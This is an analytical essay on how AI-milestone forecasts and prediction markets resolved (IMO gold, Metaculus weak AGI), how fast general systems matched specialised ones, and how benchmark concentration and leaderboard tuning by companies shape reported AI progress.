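By those terms, Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and DeepMind both announced gold-level results within a week of the exam. The undisclosed number of attempts did not disqualify the results, since Christiano's terms allowed many attempts as long as the system chose which one to submit.

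The market price stood at about 40% just before OpenAI's announcement, down from around 85% earlier, and then jumped to 93%, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion thread from that week. A reader commented on Christiano's post that the result seemed "pretty close to 'EY wins'", though perhaps not yet by the standards of the bet.

Christiano's other forecast held up, since both models failed on Problem 6. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz therefore called the outcome not "super clear cut" in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). But the bet was about the medal, and Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction but by less. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts solving the hardest problem as decisively achieved at the next olympiad, one year too late to affect his forecast.

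It is harder to say how much the result should have changed anyone's mind about AI because, as a commenter in the July thread pointed out, many forecasts did not distinguish between a system like AlphaProof and a general language model, although each would justify a different change of view. Christiano had expected language models to fail on hard combinatorics, and in 2025 they did. But he had expected a gold to come from conventional theorem proving in an easy year, and it came from language models in a year when the gold cutoff was 35.

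### Other questions about the same medal

Some questions similar to the bet resolved the other way. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some people outside the laboratory be able to run the system. Its creator resolved it No on 29 July, citing MathArena's low scores for public models. A trader asked whether Huang and Yang's result with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro should count. The creator thought not, because people who already know the solutions can steer a model towards them, or even paste in the answers and ask the model to repeat them.

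The creator then proposed a good test of whether a prompting method is task-specific. If exactly the same method took one of those models to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, which did not exist yet, the creator would pay everyone who had bet Yes double what they would have won.

Polymarket, where people trade with real money, asked whether any AI would get an IMO gold medal by 31 December 2025. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in trades. Under the rules, the answer was Yes if either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize demonstrated that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The Grand Challenge required Lean proofs from an open-source system, and the AIMO Prize requires public sharing, so two secret models that wrote in English did not qualify, regardless of their scores.

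In the last recorded trades, five months after two companies had reported gold-level scores, a No share cost 99.9 cents. Buyers were risking that amount to gain a tenth of a cent, so they plainly regarded No as settled, and they were reading the rules correctly. The question's first sentence asks about a gold medal, and anyone who bet on Yes after reading only that sentence would have lost money despite being right about the systems' mathematical performance.

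| Question | Who decides | Condition on the system | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | the two men | built before the contest | Christiano's terms met |
| Manifold, public access | the question's creator | outsiders could run it | No |
| Polymarket | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | had to win one of the two | No share at 99.9 cents |

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* similarly relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. The market explicitly allowed training on earlier olympiad questions, as students do. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a private bet, gave a 30–35% chance to an AI that had not trained on past contest questions, a condition no human medallist could meet.

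Prices on these questions were easy to misread even before the contest. Under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader noticed that real-money markets stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%, and another suggested that the real-money questions were about open-source AI. The two prices need not conflict. If a gold-level score had a 70% chance and recognition by the named organisations had a 30% chance, recognition would follow a gold-level score about 43% of the time (0.30 / 0.70). Metaculus avoided the confusion by putting the open-source condition in the title of its 2021 question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. In early 2025, its forecasters gave a median date of 2026.

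Polymarket repeated its question as *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, with the same two sources. In June, before the contest, Struct showed Yes at about 82 cents. Several AI systems got perfect scores in July, but by August Yes was at 15% to 22% on Polymarket. The most likely explanation is that early traders expected a strong result to count, then saw that neither organisation had declared a winner. But only about $10,000 was traded in total, and many of the June trades were for less than $20, so a few people could have moved the price that far.

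### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 was released. It specifies four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The system must reliably pass a Turing test that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a long-running contest for conversational programs. It must do well on Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms.

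The last two tests limit preparation. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and the system must have had the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play in the game. MuZero scored zero on this game after nearly 900 times that much play.

A further clause requires one "unified" system, which must not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one test. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays a game.

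Whether the clause rules out much else is in dispute. One argument is that somebody could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would satisfy the clause, because the same weights would do all three tasks, with no identifiable separate part playing the game, and it could talk about everything it did. Yet it would be as thoroughly prepared for its tests as the invented crossword solver was for crosswords, and the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The reply is that nobody seems to have built such a system, although it looks feasible.

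The argument is right about the wording. The clause concerns how the parts of a system fit together, not how its builders prepared it, and a single network easily satisfies it. Only the limits on SAT exams and hours of play restrict preparation, and those apply to two of the four tests. The clause also predates agents that write their own tools. If a general model wrote a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, as GPT-6 Astra wrote a harness for NetHack, a judge would have to decide whether that program was a specialised part or something the unified system had done.

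Another Metaculus question, which has a similar gap, asks when an AI could, on request, build a programming system that can write a speech-transcription program "from scratch". Some commenters think models can already do this, because a standard recipe takes fewer than a hundred lines of code. But the background to the question is about AI that designs better versions of itself, which would require new designs. Forecasters who read the question differently are predicting different events, so their median is not a forecast of either.

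### Why the date moved later

When a trader opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By June 2025 the median had moved to February 2027, and by mid-2026 it was September 2027, according to a list published by Metaculus.

| Forecast made | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
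|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Someone who follows only the median might conclude that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. But part of any such movement is automatic. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the event happens by date $t$. If it has not happened by date $s$, and forecasters have learned nothing else, the new median $m$ satisfies

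$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(s)}{2}.$$

In June 2025, forecasters gave the event a 25% chance of happening by 20 November 2025. When it hadn't happened by then, the median should have moved to the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance. That date is halfway, in probability, between February 2027 and December 2029, or around the first half of 2028. By mid-2026 the median should have been later still.

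The actual median in mid-2026 was September 2027, earlier than this calculation gives. The forecasters had apparently become more optimistic than their 2025 forecast implied, although the published date had moved seven months later. The expected wait had shrunk from 20 months to a little over a year. Some of this change could be an artefact, since different people may have been forecasting and some may not have updated their numbers.

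The calculation cannot explain the earlier move, from October 2025 to February 2027, because that happened before October 2025. A careful reading of the rules probably explains some of it. On Manifold, one trader bet No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator had promised to follow the consensus of industry experts and ignore the strict criteria. The creator expected an AI that deserved the name by the deadline, but bet No because the experts might not recognise it.

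Forecasts of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) moved the other way, getting earlier each year. According to figures that Mowshowitz reprinted, the median date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024, and it happened in 2025. The olympiad is held every July and companies are eager to do well at it, whereas no yearly contest combines a Turing test, pronoun questions, the SAT and an old Atari game.

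### Whether only the Atari game is left

In 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, argued that current systems had met every condition for weak AGI except the Atari game, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Blockchain News reported that GPT-3 had met the Winograd condition and that GPT-4 had reached about 75% accuracy on the SAT. It also repeated a remark that forecasters now expect weak AGI later than they did before ChatGPT.

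The claim is roughly right about what the models can do, but it doesn't follow the question's rules. A score of 75% is different from the 75th percentile, and the figure ignores the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders cannot check whether a model met that limit, and one trained on much of the web probably did not. The three achievements also belong to different models, while the question requires a single system. GPT-4's successors could very likely do all the paper tests, but this is a plausible guess rather than a recorded result.

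Forecasters seem to have expected obstacles besides Montezuma's Revenge. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a limit of 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. Its median forecast in 2025 was 28 February 2026, about a year before the median for the whole set of tests. A system that learns the game in half an hour should have little trouble with the 100-hour limit, so the extra year presumably reflects the other conditions, including the requirement for a single system. The comparison is rough, because only 61 people had answered the narrower question and the two questions may define success differently.

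*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an attempt to play games with Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through the screen, to see how close a general product was to meeting the terms of the Metaculus question. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The essay nevertheless describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program for Atari games, had both shown surprising generality. But those were two systems, each general in its own way, and the unified clause was meant to exclude that combination.

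### What the date is a forecast of

The question's full title includes the words "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A company could therefore have a capable model for years without the question resolving, because someone would still have to run four ageing tests on one system, respect the limits on preparation, and publish the result. Companies have little commercial reason to do this. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about learning new games than the absence of a *Montezuma's Revenge* result.

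A median of September 2027 is therefore a forecast of when a particular public demonstration will happen. It is not evidence that AI cannot already do most of what the question describes, or that progress slowed when the date moved. The change in the date does give some information after adjusting for the time that has passed, and so does the width of the forecast. In mid-2026, the middle half of the forecast still covered more than three years, which shows a lot of disagreement about when AI would pass a set of tests that a college graduate could pass.

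The date also doesn't apply to AGI in a stronger sense, which the same Metaculus list covers in a separate question about the first "general AI system", without "weakly". That question's median is 8 November 2030, and its middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Headlines that put AGI in 2027 and in 2030 could therefore both be quoting Metaculus on the same day.

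## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Metaculus forecasters have to predict when AI will reach a milestone, but for past milestones, both the date and the time it took a more general system to do the same thing are on record. "General" can mean one method that works on several tasks or one trained model that does many, so each row of the table gives the meaning that applies.

| Milestone | First system to reach it | What people engineered for it | First more general system to match it | Time between |
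|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | chess chips, about 8,000 patterns, an opening book | AlphaZero, December 2017 (one method) | 20 years |
| | | | none yet by its own play (one trained model) | 29 years so far |
| Beating a top Go professional | AlphaGo, March 2016 | Go features, training on human games | AlphaZero, December 2017 (one method) | 21 months |
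| Winning ImageNet with learned features | AlexNet, 2012 | little beyond training on the contest's labels | CLIP, 2021 (one trained model) | about 8 years |
| Medal score at the IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | training in Lean, a geometry program, translation by hand | OpenAI's and DeepMind's language models, July 2025 (one trained model, by the companies' account) | 12 months |
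| Competitive score at the IOI | o1-ioi, 2024 | extra programming training, a tuned selection procedure | o3, early 2025 (one trained model, tested afterwards) | about 5 months |
| Language model finishing a Pokémon game | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Joel Zhang's harness, May 2025 | a map, text labels, puzzle planners | Claude Fable 5 on screenshots alone, 2026 (one trained model) | about a year |
| More than half of ARC-AGI-1 | contest entry, 2024 | further training on each puzzle's examples | o3 preview, December 2024 (one trained model, which had practised on public puzzles) | weeks |
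| Beating the top student at the IOI | NVIDIA's system, August 2026 | fine-tuning on contest problems, a contest harness | none known on the same problems | 4 months so far |

No system in the table learns unfamiliar tasks without its builders' help. Most of these milestones did not test that ability, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which do test it, are less than a year old.

### What the gaps measure

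A single paper on AlphaZero ended both gaps, so the 20 years in chess and the 21 months in Go differ only in when they began. The chess gap began early because exhaustive search works in chess and because IBM was willing to pay for special chips. According to Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), such chips were rare because general processors were improving so fast that special-purpose machines seldom paid for themselves. Chess was an exception because the prestige of beating a human opponent attracted corporate sponsors. A long gap may therefore mainly show how early a well-funded team could reach the milestone with task-specific engineering.

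Chess is also the clearest case in which one kind of generality has been achieved without another. The strongest general models are rated about 2200 on Lichess, still far below Kasparov's level, though Lichess ratings are not directly comparable with his.

The short gaps since 2024 have a different cause. By then, teams were building their specialised systems from general ones. OpenAI's o1-ioi was o1 with extra training and a selection procedure, and o3 was the next model in the same line, so the five-month gap is close to the interval between two releases. Confirmation in a live contest took longer. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI's entry rose from the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI to the 98th in 2025, when general models and a light harness replaced the tuned system. The programming gap is also longer if it is counted from AlphaCode, which was already close to the median entrant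 in contests from December 2021. The first general model to do clearly better was probably o1 in 2024, nearly three years later.

The length of the gap in olympiad mathematics depends on which evidence one accepts. The 12-month figure relies on two companies' statements about private models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the first public model with a perfect score, came two years after AlphaProof, and other AI models marked its proofs. NVIDIA's results at the same olympiad suggest some caution about such marking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that two model-based graders gave the company's entry about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. Both model-based graders had credited proofs on Problems 3 and 6 that earned one point each from the official graders, so using a second AI grader did not catch the mistake. An error of that size would still leave GPT-5.6 Sol far above the gold cutoff.

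### Whether general methods always catch up

In every row with an end date, a more general system at least matched the original result, and usually beat it by a wide margin. General systems therefore tend to catch up with earlier specialised results, but specialised systems can still be the best, as in chess. Stockfish regained the lead over Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's more general method, after its developers borrowed the idea of using a neural network in 2020 but kept its chess-specific search. It has won most of the main computer championships against Leela since then. In 2025, the best chat models also still did worse on ImageNet than dedicated image classifiers.

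The 2026 IOI is a less convincing counterexample. NVIDIA's contest system has the best known score on those problems, but nobody entered a general system to compare it with. Shortly before the IOI, OpenAI's system had beaten the human finalists in both contests of the AtCoder finals, another top programming competition. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI has stressed throughout its contest results that it did not train the systems for each competition. If that is also true of the AtCoder system, general systems were not obviously behind in August.

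Specialisation still helped NVIDIA get a good score from a small model. Ficek and colleagues report that the contest version of the small Nemotron earned 48.5% of the 2025 IOI points on a single attempt. The large Nemotron, without contest training but with about 18 times as many active weights, earned 45.5%. Since contest training helps weak models most, its value falls as general models improve, though it may remain the cheaper option for someone with little hardware.

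"Always" is also hard to test, because the claim has no deadline. General models caught up fastest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work and customers will pay for the skill. Few customers need a language model that plays chess at 2800 when a free engine already does. The 29-year gap therefore probably reflects what developers chose to train as much as what general models can learn.

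### Which doubts were right

People who discount a milestone are usually accused of moving the goalposts. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) makes this complaint when discussing Deep Blue, but it also describes a Stanford competition in which programs must play games they have not seen before. Deep Blue's critics wanted much the same thing, which the competition's rules required in advance.

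A doubt can be checked if it includes a prediction. The doubt about Deep Blue's narrowness held up well, since little except its search carried over to later systems. Epoch AI's doubt about AlphaProof held up partly, since within a year the leading olympiad systems were writing proofs in ordinary prose and Lean was used mainly to check proofs.

Later results weakened other doubts. Girshick and colleagues soon answered the suspicion that AlexNet's features would be of little use outside ImageNet. Marcus and Davis's doubt that the techniques behind the two olympiad golds would help with other kinds of problem became less plausible within weeks, when OpenAI's model, which the company said it had not modified, also did well at the IOI. The IOI result doesn't settle whether the techniques help with problems that have no checkable answer. Marcus and Davis had a stronger case when they asked for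 disclosure.

Doubts about o3 and the Pokémon harnesses were justified for a while. o3 did very badly on ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini's early lead over Claude owed a lot to Zhang's map and planners. But within about a year and a half, newer models had largely solved ARC-AGI-2 and were playing Pokémon from screenshots.

There are few cases, but where the doubts held up, the critic could point to a particular part of the system that worked only for the task and accounted for much of its performance. Critics who could only say that the builders had kept their methods secret had a fair complaint but no basis for a forecast. Searle's objection to Deep Blue, that no computation amounts to thinking, implied no prediction about what machines would do next, so these results can't count for or against it.

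### Crowding onto a few benchmarks

Researchers have not measured what arguments over milestones did to the field. They have measured what competition over benchmarks did, which is the closest available evidence. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers that volunteers edit. They divided it into 133 research areas, such as face recognition, and calculated how unevenly the papers in each area used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and there are $n$ datasets with an average of $\bar{x}$ uses, then

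$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient $G_s$ is 0 when all datasets get equal use and 1 when one dataset gets all of it. For example, if an area has five datasets, one used 17 times and four used twice each, the double sum is 120 and the denominator is 250, so $G_s = 1.25 \times 120/250 = 0.60$. The median across areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for each area's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language processing.

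They also found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Many areas borrowed their tests from others. For example, only 7.49% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. A reported advance in one area therefore often rested on data collected for another.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar imbalance. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular fifth or so appeared in as many papers as all the rest. It used the same catalogue, so it is not an independent check. Koch and colleagues consider some crowding healthy, because researchers can only compare methods, or discover that a benchmark is bad, if many of them use it.

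Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw a stronger conclusion from interviews and computational analyses. They argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture devoted to ever-larger neural networks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. Benchmarks measured accuracy, which large networks were unusually good at, and reviewers had little else to judge those networks by because it was hard to see how they worked. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises another part of the argument, that methods such as support vector machines faded after about 2014 partly because the benchmarks did not suit them.

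Those methods may instead have faded because neural networks worked better, and no one can rerun the decade with different tests to find out. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson credits benchmarks with breaking an older orthodoxy. He says there was a stigma around deep learning, and it took striking results on a test that everyone understood to change minds. On his account, ImageNet first widened the range of methods researchers took seriously, though it could still have narrowed that range later.

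### Two lotteries

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests. It recalculated the average scores of more than 55 language models for every possible subset of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE suite. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another. Many of the models were variants of one design, so small differences could easily reorder them. The rankings would probably change less for systems as far apart as AlexNet and its 2012 rivals.

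When a benchmark suite averages its scores, a model that does badly on any one task may have no chance of winning. This favours well-rounded models over those that excel at a single task, even if that task is all a particular user needs. The choice to measure breadth is a judgement about which abilities matter, as the choice of chess was.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware. Researchers had combined convolutional networks with the modern training method by 1989, but ordinary processors handled the arithmetic they required badly. The networks became successful once people ran them on graphics cards made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics cards. Seen this way,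 AlexNet won partly because the games industry had already produced suitable hardware. AlphaZero later depended on chips designed for neural networks.

Hooker argues from historical examples and concedes that nobody can tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Still, the essay complicates the bitter lesson. Methods that exploit growing computation win partly because companies build the chips those methods need.

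### Building for the leaderboard

The newer studies deal with leaderboards for language models, which are supposed to measure general ability. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies had privately tested several variants of their models and could choose to publish only the best score. It also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that even limited extra data of this kind could raise a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

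Meta's Llama 4 is the plainest case of task-specific engineering aimed at a test of general quality. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Meta entered a version tuned for conversational style that differed substantially from the model it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Like DeepMind's publication of selected winning games in 2017, this misled people mainly because the company didn't clearly disclose it.

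Theorists have begun to study these incentives. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a suite as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training a model on some of the test sets is then like bribing voters, and the paper examines how many a developer must bribe to come top. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm finds the smallest set of voters to bribe. This gives some protection, but a developer can cheat without finding the smallest set. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models companies that divide their investment among several abilities. In this model, companies with different strengths can have a reason to specialise even when they all compete on one leaderboard.

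The distortion from laboratories optimising for benchmarks may be modest overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading laboratories report and ten that they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which the paper considers a small difference. It assumes that laboratories optimise for a benchmark if any of them has published a score on it, which is a crude test. General training in mathematics would raise scores in both groups, so the comparison would miss it.

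### Deep Blue as advertising and "general-purpose" as a claim

IBM spent about $5 million to stage the 1997 match, according to Business Standard, which reported at the time that Newsweek had put the match on its cover and that the match website was getting a million hits a day. The Wall Street Journal called the match a publicity coup. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* says that the 1996 match, which IBM lost, had reportedly generated more than $250 million of free favourable advertising. That would be fifty times the cost of staging the rematch, but such estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to press coverage.

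IBM had to connect chess to its customers' work to make the win matter to them. In its history of Deep Blue, IBM writes that the underlying technology helped supercomputers discover medicines, assess financial risk and study genes. This is plausible for the parallel computer that ran the program, but not for the chess chips. IBM also gives the machine's speed there as 200 million positions a second, whereas Deep Blue's engineers reported an average of 126 million in the longer searches of the match. One of those engineers, Murray Campbell, said in IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that progress since 1997 had mostly come from machine learning, which Deep Blue hardly used.

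Since 2025, companies have presented their contest entries as ordinary products, or nearly so. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) described the two olympiad models as the same ones the companies train for language, coding and science, unlike earlier systems for Go and poker. DeepMind's Thang Luong told Axios that its entry was "actually very close to the main Gemini model". The Express Tribune likewise wrote that Google had used a general-purpose model. DeepMind's own announcement also mentioned the extra training and the olympiad hints, which such news reports left out.

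Companies can also blur the distinction between general-purpose and task-specific systems by praising breadth within a narrow field. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) quotes Huawei as saying that its entry to the 2026 olympiad showed comprehensive problem-solving abilities across several areas of mathematics. A Chinese technology site had described the same entry as optimised for contests. Xiaohongshu called its result the first perfect score by a large language model under official marking, without mentioning the harness around the model in that statement.

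Calling a system "general-purpose" has commercial value because it makes a medal evidence about a product customers can use. The description can also be accurate, as later public models showed for mathematics. A useful test is to give the model on sale the same problems and a plain instruction, and see whether it does about as well. *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming competitions, objects more broadly that companies market AI by using contest programming to measure its capability, although contest tasks often differ from industrial ones. It adds that many olympiad contestants are minors who never agreed to appear in stories about machines beating them.

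### Recruitment, investment and credit

The evidence on who gains from a milestone is thin. A TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana (2025) says that being publicly seen as ahead can greatly affect hiring, and that olympiad results matter more than others because many AI researchers come from competitive mathematics. This is reasonable, but the article gives no figures on applications or hires. It does show that the companies cared about how credit was shared, since DeepMind staff publicly criticised OpenAI for announcing its score too soon after the students' results and for not having the IMO evaluate its entry.

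On investment, EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says that supercomputer sales boomed after the match and favourable publicity added billions to IBM's market value. American share prices were rising quickly in 1997 anyway, so only a comparison with similar companies could isolate the effect of the match. For language models, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. Good models would tend to rank high and be widely adopted even if customers ignored the rankings.

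Credit is easier to trace in single cases than to measure. The three engineers who built Deep Blue divided the Fredkin Prize, while IBM kept the much larger winner's purse for research. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the deep learning revolution from AlexNet and cites a 2015 review in *Nature* that called AlexNet the catalyst. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun wrote the review, and Hinton had also helped create AlexNet. Many others agree that AlexNet was the catalyst, but this influential account came from researchers who had won the argument over deep learning. Koch and colleagues suspect that successful benchmarks similarly bring lasting prestige to the institutions that introduce them, but say their data cannot show whether those institutions then steer what the field studies.
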